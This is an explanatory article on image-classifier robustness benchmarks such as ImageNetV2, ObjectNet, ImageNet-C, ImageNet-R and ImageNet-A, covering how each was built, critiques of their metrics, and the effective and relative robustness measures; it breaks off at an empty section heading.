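# What image robustness benchmarks showed about model size, pretraining and data augmentation

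## What robustness means for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. Its robustness is how well it keeps giving right answers when pictures differ from those in its training data, such as when the same objects appear in fog, in a drawing or from an odd angle. From 2018 onward, researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, built test sets to measure robustness. They wanted to know whether larger networks, more training data or deliberately altered training images make a classifier more robust, or only more accurate in general.

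Most of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers gathered from the web and sorted with the help of paid online workers. The common version has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and a separate validation set of 50,000 images, which is the usual test set. A classifier turns the pixels of an image into 1,000 scores, one for each class. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the correct class tends to score highest on the training images. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images whose label matches the highest-scoring class, and top-5 accuracy is the share whose label is among the five highest-scoring classes. Researchers usually mean top-1 when they just say "accuracy". Standard accuracy is a model's accuracy on a test set drawn like its training data, here usually the ImageNet validation set.

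A few models recur in the literature. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means it slides small learned filters across the image. Its win in the annual ImageNet contest in 2012 brought deep learning into wide use in computer vision. ResNet, from 2015, added shortcuts around layers, which made much deeper networks trainable. The number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers, so ResNet-50 has 50. ResNeXt modifies ResNet by splitting each block of layers into parallel branches. Vision transformers, which became prominent from 2020, cut the image into patches and compute a description of each patch using all the others. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from web images paired with captions. It classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best.

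### Why a high score can mislead

The validation images were collected the same way as the training images, so a network can use accidental patterns from that process on both sets. Many of the images came from Flickr, an image-sharing site where people post pictures they want others to see, mostly of objects in their usual places and the usual way up. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which networks could still name an object from the background alone, after the experimenters had removed the object from the image. A network that relies on such cues can score very well on the validation set, and the score doesn't show that it relies on them.

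A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested on, and shifted accuracy is the model's accuracy on the differing test set. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides shifts into two kinds. Synthetic shifts come from altering existing images with software, for instance by adding noise or blur, as in the ImageNet-C test set. Natural shifts come from unaltered images that differ from the training set, such as the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R or the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. Experimenters can easily produce synthetic shifts, specify them exactly and apply them to any image. But these shifts may not represent the changes a classifier encounters in use, because a change such as a different kitchen can't be specified by a formula.

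Robustness can also mean performance on average or performance at worst. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, give a formula for each. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct label. Ordinary accuracy is then the probability that f(x) = y. For the average case, take a set C of corruptions, each a function c that turns a clean image into a damaged one:

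average-case robustness = average over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

A classifier's robustness to corruption is its average accuracy on corrupted images, with each type of corruption weighted by how often it occurs in the world. If a classifier gets 60% of blurred images right, 50% of foggy ones and 40% of noisy ones, and the three are equally common, its robustness is 50%.

The worst case replaces the average with a minimum. Here δ is a small change to the pixel values, and b is a limit on its size:

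worst-case robustness = minimum over all δ smaller than b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

This is the accuracy that remains after an attacker with knowledge of the classifier chooses the most damaging change within the limit. The formula as written has one δ for all images, but in practice attackers compute a new one for each. Adversarial changes can be invisible to a person and still sharply reduce the accuracy of a classifier that performs tolerably on foggy images. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose to measure the average case. They compared this to speech recognition, where researchers give more attention to wind and street noise than to hostile audio because such noise is always present.

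### Two test sets of ordinary photographs

A classifier can lose considerable accuracy on new images even when nobody meant them to differ from the original ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to build a second ImageNet validation set the same way as the first. They took candidate images from Flickr, from roughly the same years, and showed them in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who clicked every image that contained the named object. The share of workers who click an image is its selection frequency, which roughly measures how plainly the object appears. The researchers also measured it for a sample of the original images, then drew ten new images per class so that the two sets had matching selection frequencies. These 10,000 new images are called ImageNetV2.

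When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on a new test set, accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. AlexNet dropped from 56.5% to 44.0%, and ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%. The best model's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%, which they estimated was equal to about five years of progress.

Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were a little harder, not because models had overfit to the original test set. Researchers had tuned their models against the same validation images for years, so overfitting should have hurt the newest models most, since they had the most tuning behind them. Instead, the newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The experiments also showed directly that small choices in collecting images matter a great deal. The average drop shrank to 3.2 points when the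 researchers kept only images with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and accuracy rose 2.1 points above the original when they used the images most often selected for each class.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes the images' greater difficulty to the way selection frequencies were matched. About ten workers judged each image, so every selection frequency was a noisy estimate. The paper compares this to two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Suppose each coin is flipped ten times and only the fair coins that land heads every time are kept. Their record matches that of the rigged pile, but another ten flips would reveal the difference. Similarly, the raw Flickr pool contains more unclear pictures than the finished ImageNet does, so a Flickr image with a high score is more likely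 to have been rated too generously than an ImageNet image with the same score.

In a simplified model from the same paper, the "matched" set is a blend of the intended distribution and the unfiltered pool. With n workers per image, the pool's weight in the blend is (α + β) / (n + α + β), where α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies in the pool. For the illustrative values α = β = 2 and ten workers, the weight is 4/14, or 29%.

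Engstrom and colleagues then collected new judgements from 40 workers per image. The original images averaged 85.2% and ImageNetV2 80.7%, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly ahead in the first measurement. After they corrected for this difference using a fitted statistical model, 3.6 percentage points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Simple reweighting with the new judgements leaves 5.7 points, and adding a standard bias correction leaves 4.6. The exact remainder is therefore uncertain, but by every method most of the drop comes from the way the set was matched.

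This affects how to interpret the drop more than its size. The classifiers still get those photographs wrong, and Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on both sets. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, also criticize the scoring, because a picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, while the test accepts only one answer. When they allowed each of 315 models as many guesses as an image has valid labels, the gap between the two sets narrowed substantially. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that nearly 48% of ImageNetV2 images have two or more valid labels. It is less clear that the two sets differ enough in this respect to explain the gap. An earlier hand count, which Anzaku and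 colleagues cite, found several valid labels in 30.0% of original images and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 images. On those figures, the extra multi-label images could account for at most 4.4 percentage points of the drop, unless multi-label images in ImageNetV2 also have more valid labels each. This explanation may also overlap with Engstrom and colleagues', so it would be wrong to add the two effects together.

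Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to differ from ImageNet. They paid nearly 6,000 workers to photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions on which of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 object rotations to use. The workers saw no example pictures, so that they would not look for typical specimens. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and its licence forbids training on the images.

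On the classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, and ResNet-152 classified only 29% of images correctly. Accuracy varied by about 15 points between the best and worst backgrounds, by about the same amount between viewpoints, and by about 20 points between rotations. When Barbu and colleagues kept only the favourable settings, accuracy recovered most of the loss, which is good evidence that the networks had depended on objects appearing in their usual positions. People scored around 95%, but in a preliminary test where seven annotators had the easier task of naming the objects present in a scene.

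Part of the drop in accuracy arose because many of the photographs show several objects. In *ObjectNet Dataset*, Borji (2020) drew a box around the right object in each of 18,574 images and ran the classifiers on only the contents of the boxes. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over whole images in his own setup, and by perhaps 10 to 15 over the published results. He also found some wrong labels and some objects that people can barely identify. Even on his most generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remained, and he agreed with the original conclusion that the networks do badly on ObjectNet.

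### The texture-bias hypothesis

An influential explanation for such failures is that networks rely mainly on texture to recognise objects, while people rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images whose shape and texture came from different objects. They made 1,280 of these "cue-conflict" images from 16 everyday categories with style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another. In the best-known example, a ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant.

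People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Four convolutional networks classified the same images. Geirhos and colleagues computed shape bias as the proportion of answers that matched the shape, among those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people, 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

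Texture alone is nearly sufficient for classifying ImageNet images. A network restricted to patches nine pixels square, too small to contain an object's outline, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues showed that the preference for texture is not built into the architecture. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result made 81% of its choices by shape. Noise and blur disturb fine surface detail, and line drawings have none, but the outline survives in all three cases. If the hypothesis is right, a network that relied more on shape should therefore withstand such changes better.

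The experiment has drawn criticism, mostly for its images. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that they contain far more texture than shape, because the texture also fills the background. The preference for texture rose as the experimenters gradually changed the background from white to the original pattern. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) notes that the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have nudged undecided people towards shape. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022), which used unfamiliar shapes and textures, found that trained networks chose by shape more often than untrained ones, so training seems to increase the preference for shape, though not by much. The percentages probably describe only these networks on these images.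 The change from 22% to 81% is more reliable, since the images were the same before and after.

### Three proposed remedies

By 2020 researchers had three main proposals for making classifiers more robust. The simplest was to use larger models. The second was data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the training images, such as copies with added noise or in the style of a painting, so that the network cannot depend on details that the alterations destroy. The third was pretraining, which means training on a much larger and more varied dataset before training on ImageNet.

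Two groups that included Berkeley researchers tested these proposals broadly that year. Taori and colleagues included three of the four people who created ImageNetV2. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced ImageNet-R in their paper, *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The two groups reached different conclusions about which remedies work and whether gains on artificially altered images carry over to real photographs.

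## How the three test sets were built and scored

The disagreement is partly about measurement. Each Berkeley test set differs from ordinary ImageNet photographs in its own way, and its design limits what a score on it can show.

### ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of simulated corruption, grouped into four families, to the ImageNet validation images. They applied each type at five levels of severity, so every image has 75 corrupted copies. The table gives AlexNet's average error across the five levels as a rough guide to how hard each corruption is. AlexNet's error on the uncorrupted images is 43.5%.

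| Family | Corruption | What it imitates | AlexNet's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | grain in low light | 88.6% |
| Noise | Shot noise | random variation in the light reaching a sensor | 89.4% |
| Noise | Impulse noise | stray coloured pixels from data errors | 92.3% |
| Blur | Defocus blur | a picture out of focus | 82.0% |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | a view through frosted glass | 82.6% |
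| Blur | Motion blur | a fast-moving camera | 78.6% |
| Blur | Zoom blur | a camera rushing towards the object | 79.8% |
| Weather | Snow | falling snow | 86.7% |
| Weather | Frost | ice crystals on a lens or window | 82.7% |
| Weather | Fog | fog around the object | 81.9% |
| Weather | Brightness | changing daylight | 56.5% |
| Digital | Contrast | unusual lighting | 85.3% |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | stretching of small regions | 64.6% |
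| Digital | Pixelation | enlargement of a small image | 71.8% |
| Digital | JPEG | heavy file compression | 60.7% |

The software varies the damage from image to image where it can, so each foggy image has a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a noisy image also has slight compression damage.

Researchers may train on ImageNet and any other dataset, but Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask anyone who does to disclose it. The test is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur doesn't prepare a network for other types, so a network trained on the test corruptions would get a score that overstated its general robustness. Researchers may still train with other distortions, such as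 uniform noise, cropping and mirroring. The benchmark also includes four extra corruptions, one per family, for tuning a method before the final test: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and altered colour saturation.

### Corruption error and relative corruption error

A simple average of error rates would treat a mistake in fog like a mistake in bright light, although fog hides much more of the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by AlexNet's. Let E(s, c) be the percentage of images that the model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, and let A(s, c) be AlexNet's percentage. The corruption error (CE) is

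CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ A(1, c) + A(2, c) + … + A(5, c) ]

and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 40, 50, 60, 75 and 85 percent of foggy images wrong as the fog thickens, while AlexNet gets 70, 80, 90, 95 and 98 percent wrong. The model's errors add up to 310 and AlexNet's to 433, so the model's corruption error for fog is 310/433, or 71.6 percent.

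Some of that advantage has nothing to do with fog, since a better model makes fewer mistakes on clear images too. The relative corruption error removes this head start by counting only the errors that the corruption adds:

relative CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) − 5 × E(clean) ] / [ A(1, c) + … + A(5, c) − 5 × A(clean) ]

If the model's error on clean images is 24% and AlexNet's is 43.5%, the numerator becomes 310 − 5 × 24 = 190 and the denominator 433 − 5 × 43.5 = 215.5, which gives a relative figure of 88.2%. The model makes 28% fewer errors than AlexNet in fog, but its increase in error from clean images to fog is only 12% smaller than AlexNet's. The relative mCE is the average of this relative figure over the 15 corruptions.

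The two scores can rank models differently because mCE measures how often a model fails on corrupted images, while relative mCE measures how much its error rises from clean images. ResNet-50 has a better mCE than ResNet-18, 76.7% to 84.7%, but a slightly worse relative mCE, 105.0% to 103.9%. VGG-11, an older convolutional network with 11 layers, is a more extreme case. Under JPEG compression its error rate is about the same as AlexNet's, roughly 61%, so its corruption error is 100%. But its clean error is 31.0%, so compression raises its error by about 30 percentage points, compared with 17 for AlexNet, which gives it a relative corruption error of 174%.

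mCE is the more useful measure for someone choosing a classifier for a foggy road, where the number of mistakes matters. Relative mCE is better for judging whether a newer design resists damage better or is only more accurate overall. Hendrycks and Dietterich used it to conclude that robustness had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet. But a classifier that got every image wrong, clean or damaged, would have a perfect relative mCE of zero, because it would have no accuracy to lose.

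Dividing by AlexNet's errors also weights the corruptions unevenly. Reducing a model's average error by one percentage point lowers its corruption error by 1.8 points for brightness and 1.1 for impulse noise. The relative score divides by AlexNet's loss of accuracy under each corruption, which is small for brightness, so the same improvement lowers the relative score by nearly 8 points for brightness and 2 for impulse noise. A relative mCE can therefore depend heavily on the mildest corruptions.

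### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a companion set, ImageNet-P, to test whether a classifier's prediction stays the same under tiny changes. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts from a validation image. In most sequences, each frame slightly alters the one before, for example by moving the picture one pixel to the left. The ten kinds of change include noise, blur, snow, rotation, tilt and scaling.

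The flip probability is the share of steps at which the classifier's top answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct. Noise sequences have no natural order, so each frame is compared with the clean first frame. A classifier's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's, and the mean flip rate is the average over the ten kinds. Under scaling, ResNet-18 changes its answer between adjacent frames 15.6% of the time and AlexNet 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate is 66%. A person would struggle to tell these frames apart, and nobody chose them to fool the network. As with relative mCE, a useless classifier can score well, because one that gives every image the same label never flips.

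### Criticisms of ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of average-case robustness weights corruptions by how common they are, but their benchmark counts each of the 15 corruption errors equally, even though a classifier used in a warehouse may never be given a snowy image.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, argue that no objective criterion shows whether a benchmark represents a wide range of independent corruptions. As a partial check, they propose an overlapping score, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely robustness to one corruption is tied to robustness to another. To calculate it, researchers train a network on images with the first corruption and measure how much that improves its robustness to the second, then do the reverse.

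If several corruptions in a benchmark are similar, a method that helps with one of them can raise the score on all of them, which distorts the average. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) therefore recommends that no corruption in a benchmark overlap with the rest much more than another does. Three of ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions are pixel noise, so a method that dealt only with noise could improve a fifth of the score. The paper measured overlap with ResNet-18 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, and other networks might give different values.

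Because ImageNet-C includes many types of corruption, a method that helps with only one is less likely to score well. When Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a standard denoising program over the images before a ResNet-50 classified them, the network's mCE rose from 76.7% to 82.1%. They think the program removed fine detail from images that had no noise, which increased errors on the other corruptions more than it reduced them on noise. The same program might have scored well on a test made only of noise.

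A method can obey the rule against training on the 15 test corruptions and still train on images that closely resemble them. To check for this, *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) introduced another test set, ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). The researchers wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, according to a numerical measure of similarity. They fixed this procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods scored, so they did not pick corruptions to make any method look bad. Several methods still did worse on the new set, and the paper describes generalization to dissimilar corruptions as inconsistent and typically quite poor.

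Some of the progress on ImageNet-C therefore probably came from training images that happened to resemble the test images. The ten replacement corruptions aren't a neutral sample either, because they were chosen for being different from the originals. A method's performance on a future, unknown corruption may well lie between its scores on the two sets.

The severity levels have also drawn criticism. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a network's internal representation of an image, omits severity 5, arguing that the damage often hides the object and makes classification impractical. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a wide range of corruptions, from "negligible to pulverizing". They did not report how well people classify the images at each severity, which would have shown where the images become too damaged to be a fair test.

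When a severity 5 image is too corrupted for anyone to recognise the object, AlexNet and the newer model both fail, which adds similar amounts to the top and bottom of the fraction. This pulls mCE towards 100% and makes models look more alike. In the invented example, dropping severity 5 lowers the corruption error from 71.6% to 67.2%. The order of the models should mostly stay the same, unless their scores are close.

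Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, use ImageNet-C as a case study of a narrow measure that stands in for a broad goal. They criticize its creators for urging researchers to measure robustness without explaining how to act on the result, for instance when a change improves mCE but harms accuracy or resistance to attack. Of the 74 papers in their survey, 59 gave no such advice. They also quote later work by Schneider and colleagues, who argue that ImageNet-C underestimates robustness in many applications because it assumes a model has no prior knowledge of a corruption, even if the model has already processed many images with the same corruption. A car that drives through fog for an hour, for example, could use the first minutes to adjust. ImageNet-C is still a fair test of how a model performs before it adjusts, but its scores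 shouldn't be taken as forecasts for systems that can adapt.

Finally, software blur may differ from the blur a shaky hand produces. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, checked this with Real Blurry Images, a set of 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They collected the photographs by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry", and they report that performance on the artificial blurs tracks performance on the real ones. This check covers only blur, one of the four families.

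### ImageNet-R

ImageNet-R, from the same paper, tests networks on 30,000 artistic and other renditions of objects, without any damage added by software. The R stands for renditions, which include paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos, plush toys and video-game characters. ImageNet's creators told their workers to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", so a network trained on ImageNet has seen thousands of photographs of common objects but very few drawings of them.

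Hendrycks and colleagues searched mainly on Flickr for a class name plus a style, such as "lighthouse cartoon". Amazon Mechanical Turk workers then picked out the pictures that showed the named class, using a modified version of the interface used to build ImageNetV2. Graduate students checked the results again and removed wrong labels and pictures with more than one valid label. The researchers also added line drawings from an earlier collection, after removing mirrored duplicates, all-black images and a "pirate ship" class whose images the collection's creators had gathered incorrectly.

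ImageNet-R uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Some classes, such as triceratops, already consist largely of renditions in ImageNet, so they would not test anything new. Others, such as radiators, have too few renditions because they are not a popular subject for artists. With all 1,000 classes, workers would also have had to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. The smaller list reduces labelling errors and means that a model's wrong answers are usually serious mistakes.

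Because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, its scores should be compared with scores on ordinary images from the same 200 classes. ResNet-50 gets 63.9% of ImageNet-R wrong and 7.9% of those ordinary images wrong, a gap of 56 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues report this comparison. Using the network's 23.9% error on ordinary images from all 1,000 classes would understate the gap at 40 points. Like relative mCE, the size of the gap can mislead. One ResNet-50 in their experiments had undergone adversarial training, which means training on images altered to fool the network. Its gap was only 43.5 points, yet it made more errors than the standard network on both sets. The gap was smaller because adversarial training raised the error on ordinary images more than the error on ImageNet-R.

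Hendrycks and colleagues criticise older test sets for changing several things at once, such as the camera, the place and the year, without recording which. ImageNet-R has much the same problem. An embroidered dog differs from a photographed one in texture, but probably also in outline, colour and background, and a single accuracy figure doesn't separate these effects. Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this with two further sets that vary one factor at a time. StreetView StoreFronts varies the country, year or camera in photographs of shops, and DeepFashion Remixed varies the size, viewpoint, zoom or visible portion of clothes.

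Scores on ImageNet-R also depend on what a model has been trained on. Renditions are unfamiliar to a network trained on ImageNet, but they are common on Instagram and in other web data. Some ImageNet-R images are also close to ordinary photographs.

### ImageNet-A

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A from real photographs that a classifier got wrong. They used this method, which they called adversarial filtration, to try to remove images that a network can classify correctly from the background or another accidental cue.

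They first chose 200 classes in which a mistake would be hard to excuse, like taking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes such as snow leopard, classes whose appearance had changed since 2012 such as iPod, vague ones such as spiral, and ones that tend to share a picture, such as bee and honeycomb. For each remaining class they went through these steps, which they illustrate with dragonflies:

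1. They downloaded images that users had already labelled or tagged, from iNaturalist (a site for sharing wildlife sightings), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. iNaturalist supplied 81,413 dragonflies.
2. Two ResNet-50 classifiers then named ten crops of every image. Both had trained on ImageNet. The researchers had given one of them further training on the 200 classes, and for the other they simply ignored the scores for the remaining 800. If any crop led to a correct answer, they discarded the image.
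3. They also discarded an image if either classifier gave the correct class more than 15% confidence, so that near misses would not count. After this, 8,925 dragonflies remained.
4. Some mistakes were far more common than others, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes. To get a variety of errors, the researchers made a shortlist in which no confusion appeared more than 15 times. This left 1,452 dragonflies.
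5. Graduate students who had memorised the class list picked images from the shortlist by hand, keeping clear ones that showed a single class. They chose 80 dragonflies and could have found hundreds more with extra time.

About one in a thousand dragonfly images was selected for the finished set, which has 7,500 images across all classes. The shortlist allowed at most 15 images per wrong answer, so its dragonfly images must have covered at least 97 different wrong answers. Hendrycks and colleagues had to search widely because the original ImageNet test set is so small that, for some classes, none of its images would have passed the first round of filtering.

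ImageNet-A is scored by top-1 accuracy. ImageNet classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal images from the same 200 classes, and the researchers estimate that their graduate students would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. A ResNet-50 they trained from scratch got 2.17% of it right.

### Does ImageNet-A only measure the faults of ResNet-50?

The two filtering networks score zero by construction, so their scores are uninformative. Other ResNet-50 networks probably share many of their mistakes. A critic might therefore argue that the set reflects the quirks of one design, and that a different design could score higher without being more robust.

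Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the images are also hard for models that had no part in the selection. DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with a different pattern of connections, reaches around 2% accuracy, and DeiT-small, a vision transformer with no convolutions, reaches 19.0%. They had reason to doubt beforehand that the difficulty would carry over, because in an earlier language test made by similar filtering, the examples that BERT got wrong were not reliably hard for GPT-1, a weaker model. They also trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A and found no clear improvement on the remaining 20%, where its accuracy stayed below 2%. If the filter had left a simple giveaway in the images, the network would probably have learned it, though 6,000 images is not much training data.

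This reply shows that the images are hard for classifiers in general, but not that they are equally unfair to all of them. Part of DeiT's lead over ResNet-50 could exist because the filter selected images that ResNet-50 misclassified, not images that DeiT misclassified. The selection also produces a sharp bend in the plot of ImageNet-A scores against standard accuracy.

Filtering also removes images regardless of why a classifier succeeded on them. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), on a related method called AFLite, acknowledges that removing examples with misleading cues may also remove examples that are genuinely easy. It suggests that future work consider how well people do before and after the filtering. ImageNet-A is filtered more heavily than most such sets, because it keeps only the hardest images and drops those of medium difficulty as well. An accuracy of 2% on it therefore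 doesn't measure how often a classifier fails in normal use. The filter removed 89% of the images in the dragonfly pool because each had at least one crop or confidence score good enough to disqualify it.

### Labels and backgrounds in ImageNet-A

Filtering by mistakes also lets in mislabelled photographs. If a user has given a photograph the wrong tag, a classifier that names the object correctly counts as wrong, and the photograph passes the filter. Only the final check by hand can catch it. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, had ten volunteers go through the whole set and draw a box around the labelled object. They removed 127 images that showed objects of several classes or that the volunteers couldn't recognise even with the label in front of them. One picture labelled "ambulance" had no ambulance in it, and the "cucumber"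 slices in another were an eye mask. The 127 images make up 1.7% of the set, far too few to explain the low scores.

The backgrounds matter much more. Compared with ImageNet, the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be small, in cluttered scenes or in odd places, such as a stingray lying on a beach. Hendrycks and colleagues had already noticed that networks labelled hummingbird feeders as hummingbirds and snow as shovels. Li and colleagues tested how much the backgrounds contribute by running classifiers on only the contents of the volunteers' boxes. Accuracy rose from 0% to 25.2% for ResNet-50, and from 38.1% to 49.3% for EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network.

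Cropping also enlarges the object, so the researchers tested ResNet-50 again with the objects kept at about their original size. It scored 16.9%, which they attribute to removing the background, and they attribute the rest to enlargement. This probably overstates the effect of the background. The images had been selected because ResNet-50 failed on them, so almost any change would let it get some of them right by chance. EfficientNet-B7 was not used in the filtering, so its gain of 11 points is a better guide, although it also combines the effects of removing the background and changing the object's size.

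Whether this is a fault in the test depends on its purpose. Li and colleagues accept that an ideal classifier would cope with small objects and strange settings, but point out that many practical systems first detect the object and then classify only that region. For such systems, a test dominated by backgrounds measures the wrong thing. They made an alternative, ImageNet-A-Plus, by cropping the images so that each object fills about as much of the frame as it would in ImageNet. They dropped extremely small objects and ran the ResNet-50 filter again, which left 3,286 images. The best model they tried got 49.6% right, so backgrounds can't explain all the errors.

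People did better than the models, but less well than the original estimate of 90% might suggest. Li and colleagues trained four volunteers on the 200 classes, and two dropped out after failing to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The other two scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 images from ImageNet-A-Plus. For 92% of the images, at least one of the two was right, so few images were unrecognizable. The models also tended to do worse on the images that the volunteers got wrong. Two people are a small sample, and the second round of filtering may have made these images harder than the average ImageNet-A image. Still, people who did not help choose the pictures could realistically score well below 90% on ImageNet-A.

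## Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier's score on any of these test sets depends both on its general accuracy and on how much accuracy it loses when the images change. Taori and colleagues compare two hypothetical models. One has a standard accuracy of 80% and a shifted accuracy of 75%, and the other has 90% and 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 percentage points while the first loses only 5, so Taori and colleagues call the first more robust. Models that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so a higher shifted score alone doesn't show that a technique has made a model more robust.

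The drop in accuracy isn't a reliable measure of robustness either because, like relative mCE, it can make a weak classifier look good. Judging whether a drop is unusually small requires knowing how much accuracy an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would lose.

### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues estimated this by running 204 existing ImageNet classifiers in 213 test settings, which gave about a billion predictions. They count 78 standard models trained on the usual ImageNet images without a robustness technique, 86 models that used such a technique, and 30 trained on substantially more data. These add up to 194, ten short of the total. The settings include ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, two collections of video frames, 38 types of corruption, images repainted by style transfer and four adversarial attacks.

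For each natural shift, they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted test set against its standard accuracy. They then fitted a straight line through only the standard models, as a baseline for what ordinary training achieves. When a shifted test set covered only some of the ImageNet classes, they computed standard accuracy on the same classes.

Both axes use the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy x with ln(x / (1 − x)). This stretches the distances near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for much more than a rise from 50% to 51%, and the line can never predict a score above 100%. Taori and colleagues chose the scale because it gave the best fit. If β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a standard accuracy of x, then

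effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(standard accuracy)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the line is logit(shifted) = 0.9 × logit(standard) − 0.5. A model with a standard accuracy of 76% has a standard logit of 1.153. The line then gives a shifted logit of 0.537, or a shifted accuracy of 63.1%. If the model actually scores 66%, its effective robustness is 2.9 percentage points. For a model with a standard accuracy of 85%, the line predicts a shifted accuracy of 74.3%. If that model scores 74%, it has no effective robustness, even though its shifted accuracy is 8 points higher than the first model's.

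A harmful change can look like an improvement if effective robustness is the only measure. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple way to beat the baseline, which is to replace some of an ordinary model's answers with random guesses. Suppose a model lies on the invented line, with 85% standard accuracy and 74.3% shifted accuracy, and guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of the images. Its standard accuracy falls to about 42.6% and its shifted accuracy to 37.2%. The line predicts a shifted accuracy of only 31.6% at that standard accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of more than 5 points.

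Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness, which compares a model with the version of itself that lacks the intervention:

relative robustness = shifted accuracy with the intervention − shifted accuracy without it

The sabotaged model's relative robustness is 37.2 − 74.3, or about −37 points. Relative robustness isn't enough on its own either. If making a model larger raised its standard accuracy from 76% to 85%, and it stayed close to the line, its relative robustness would be about 11 points, but the higher standard accuracy would explain all of that gain. A technique needs a positive score on both measures to show that it improves accuracy on shifted images by more than its effect on standard accuracy would predict.

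Some techniques do well on one measure of robustness and poorly on the other. In ImageNet-Vid-Robust, one of the video tests, a model must correctly classify a frame and up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and one wrong answer counts as a failure. ResNet-50 models with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 4.3 points here, but an average relative robustness of −8.5. Their accuracy fell less between the single frame and the worst neighbour than the baseline predicted, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still classified more of the worst frames correctly. Few models in the testbed did well on both measures under natural shifts, and the main exceptions were trained on much more data.

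### How well the line fits

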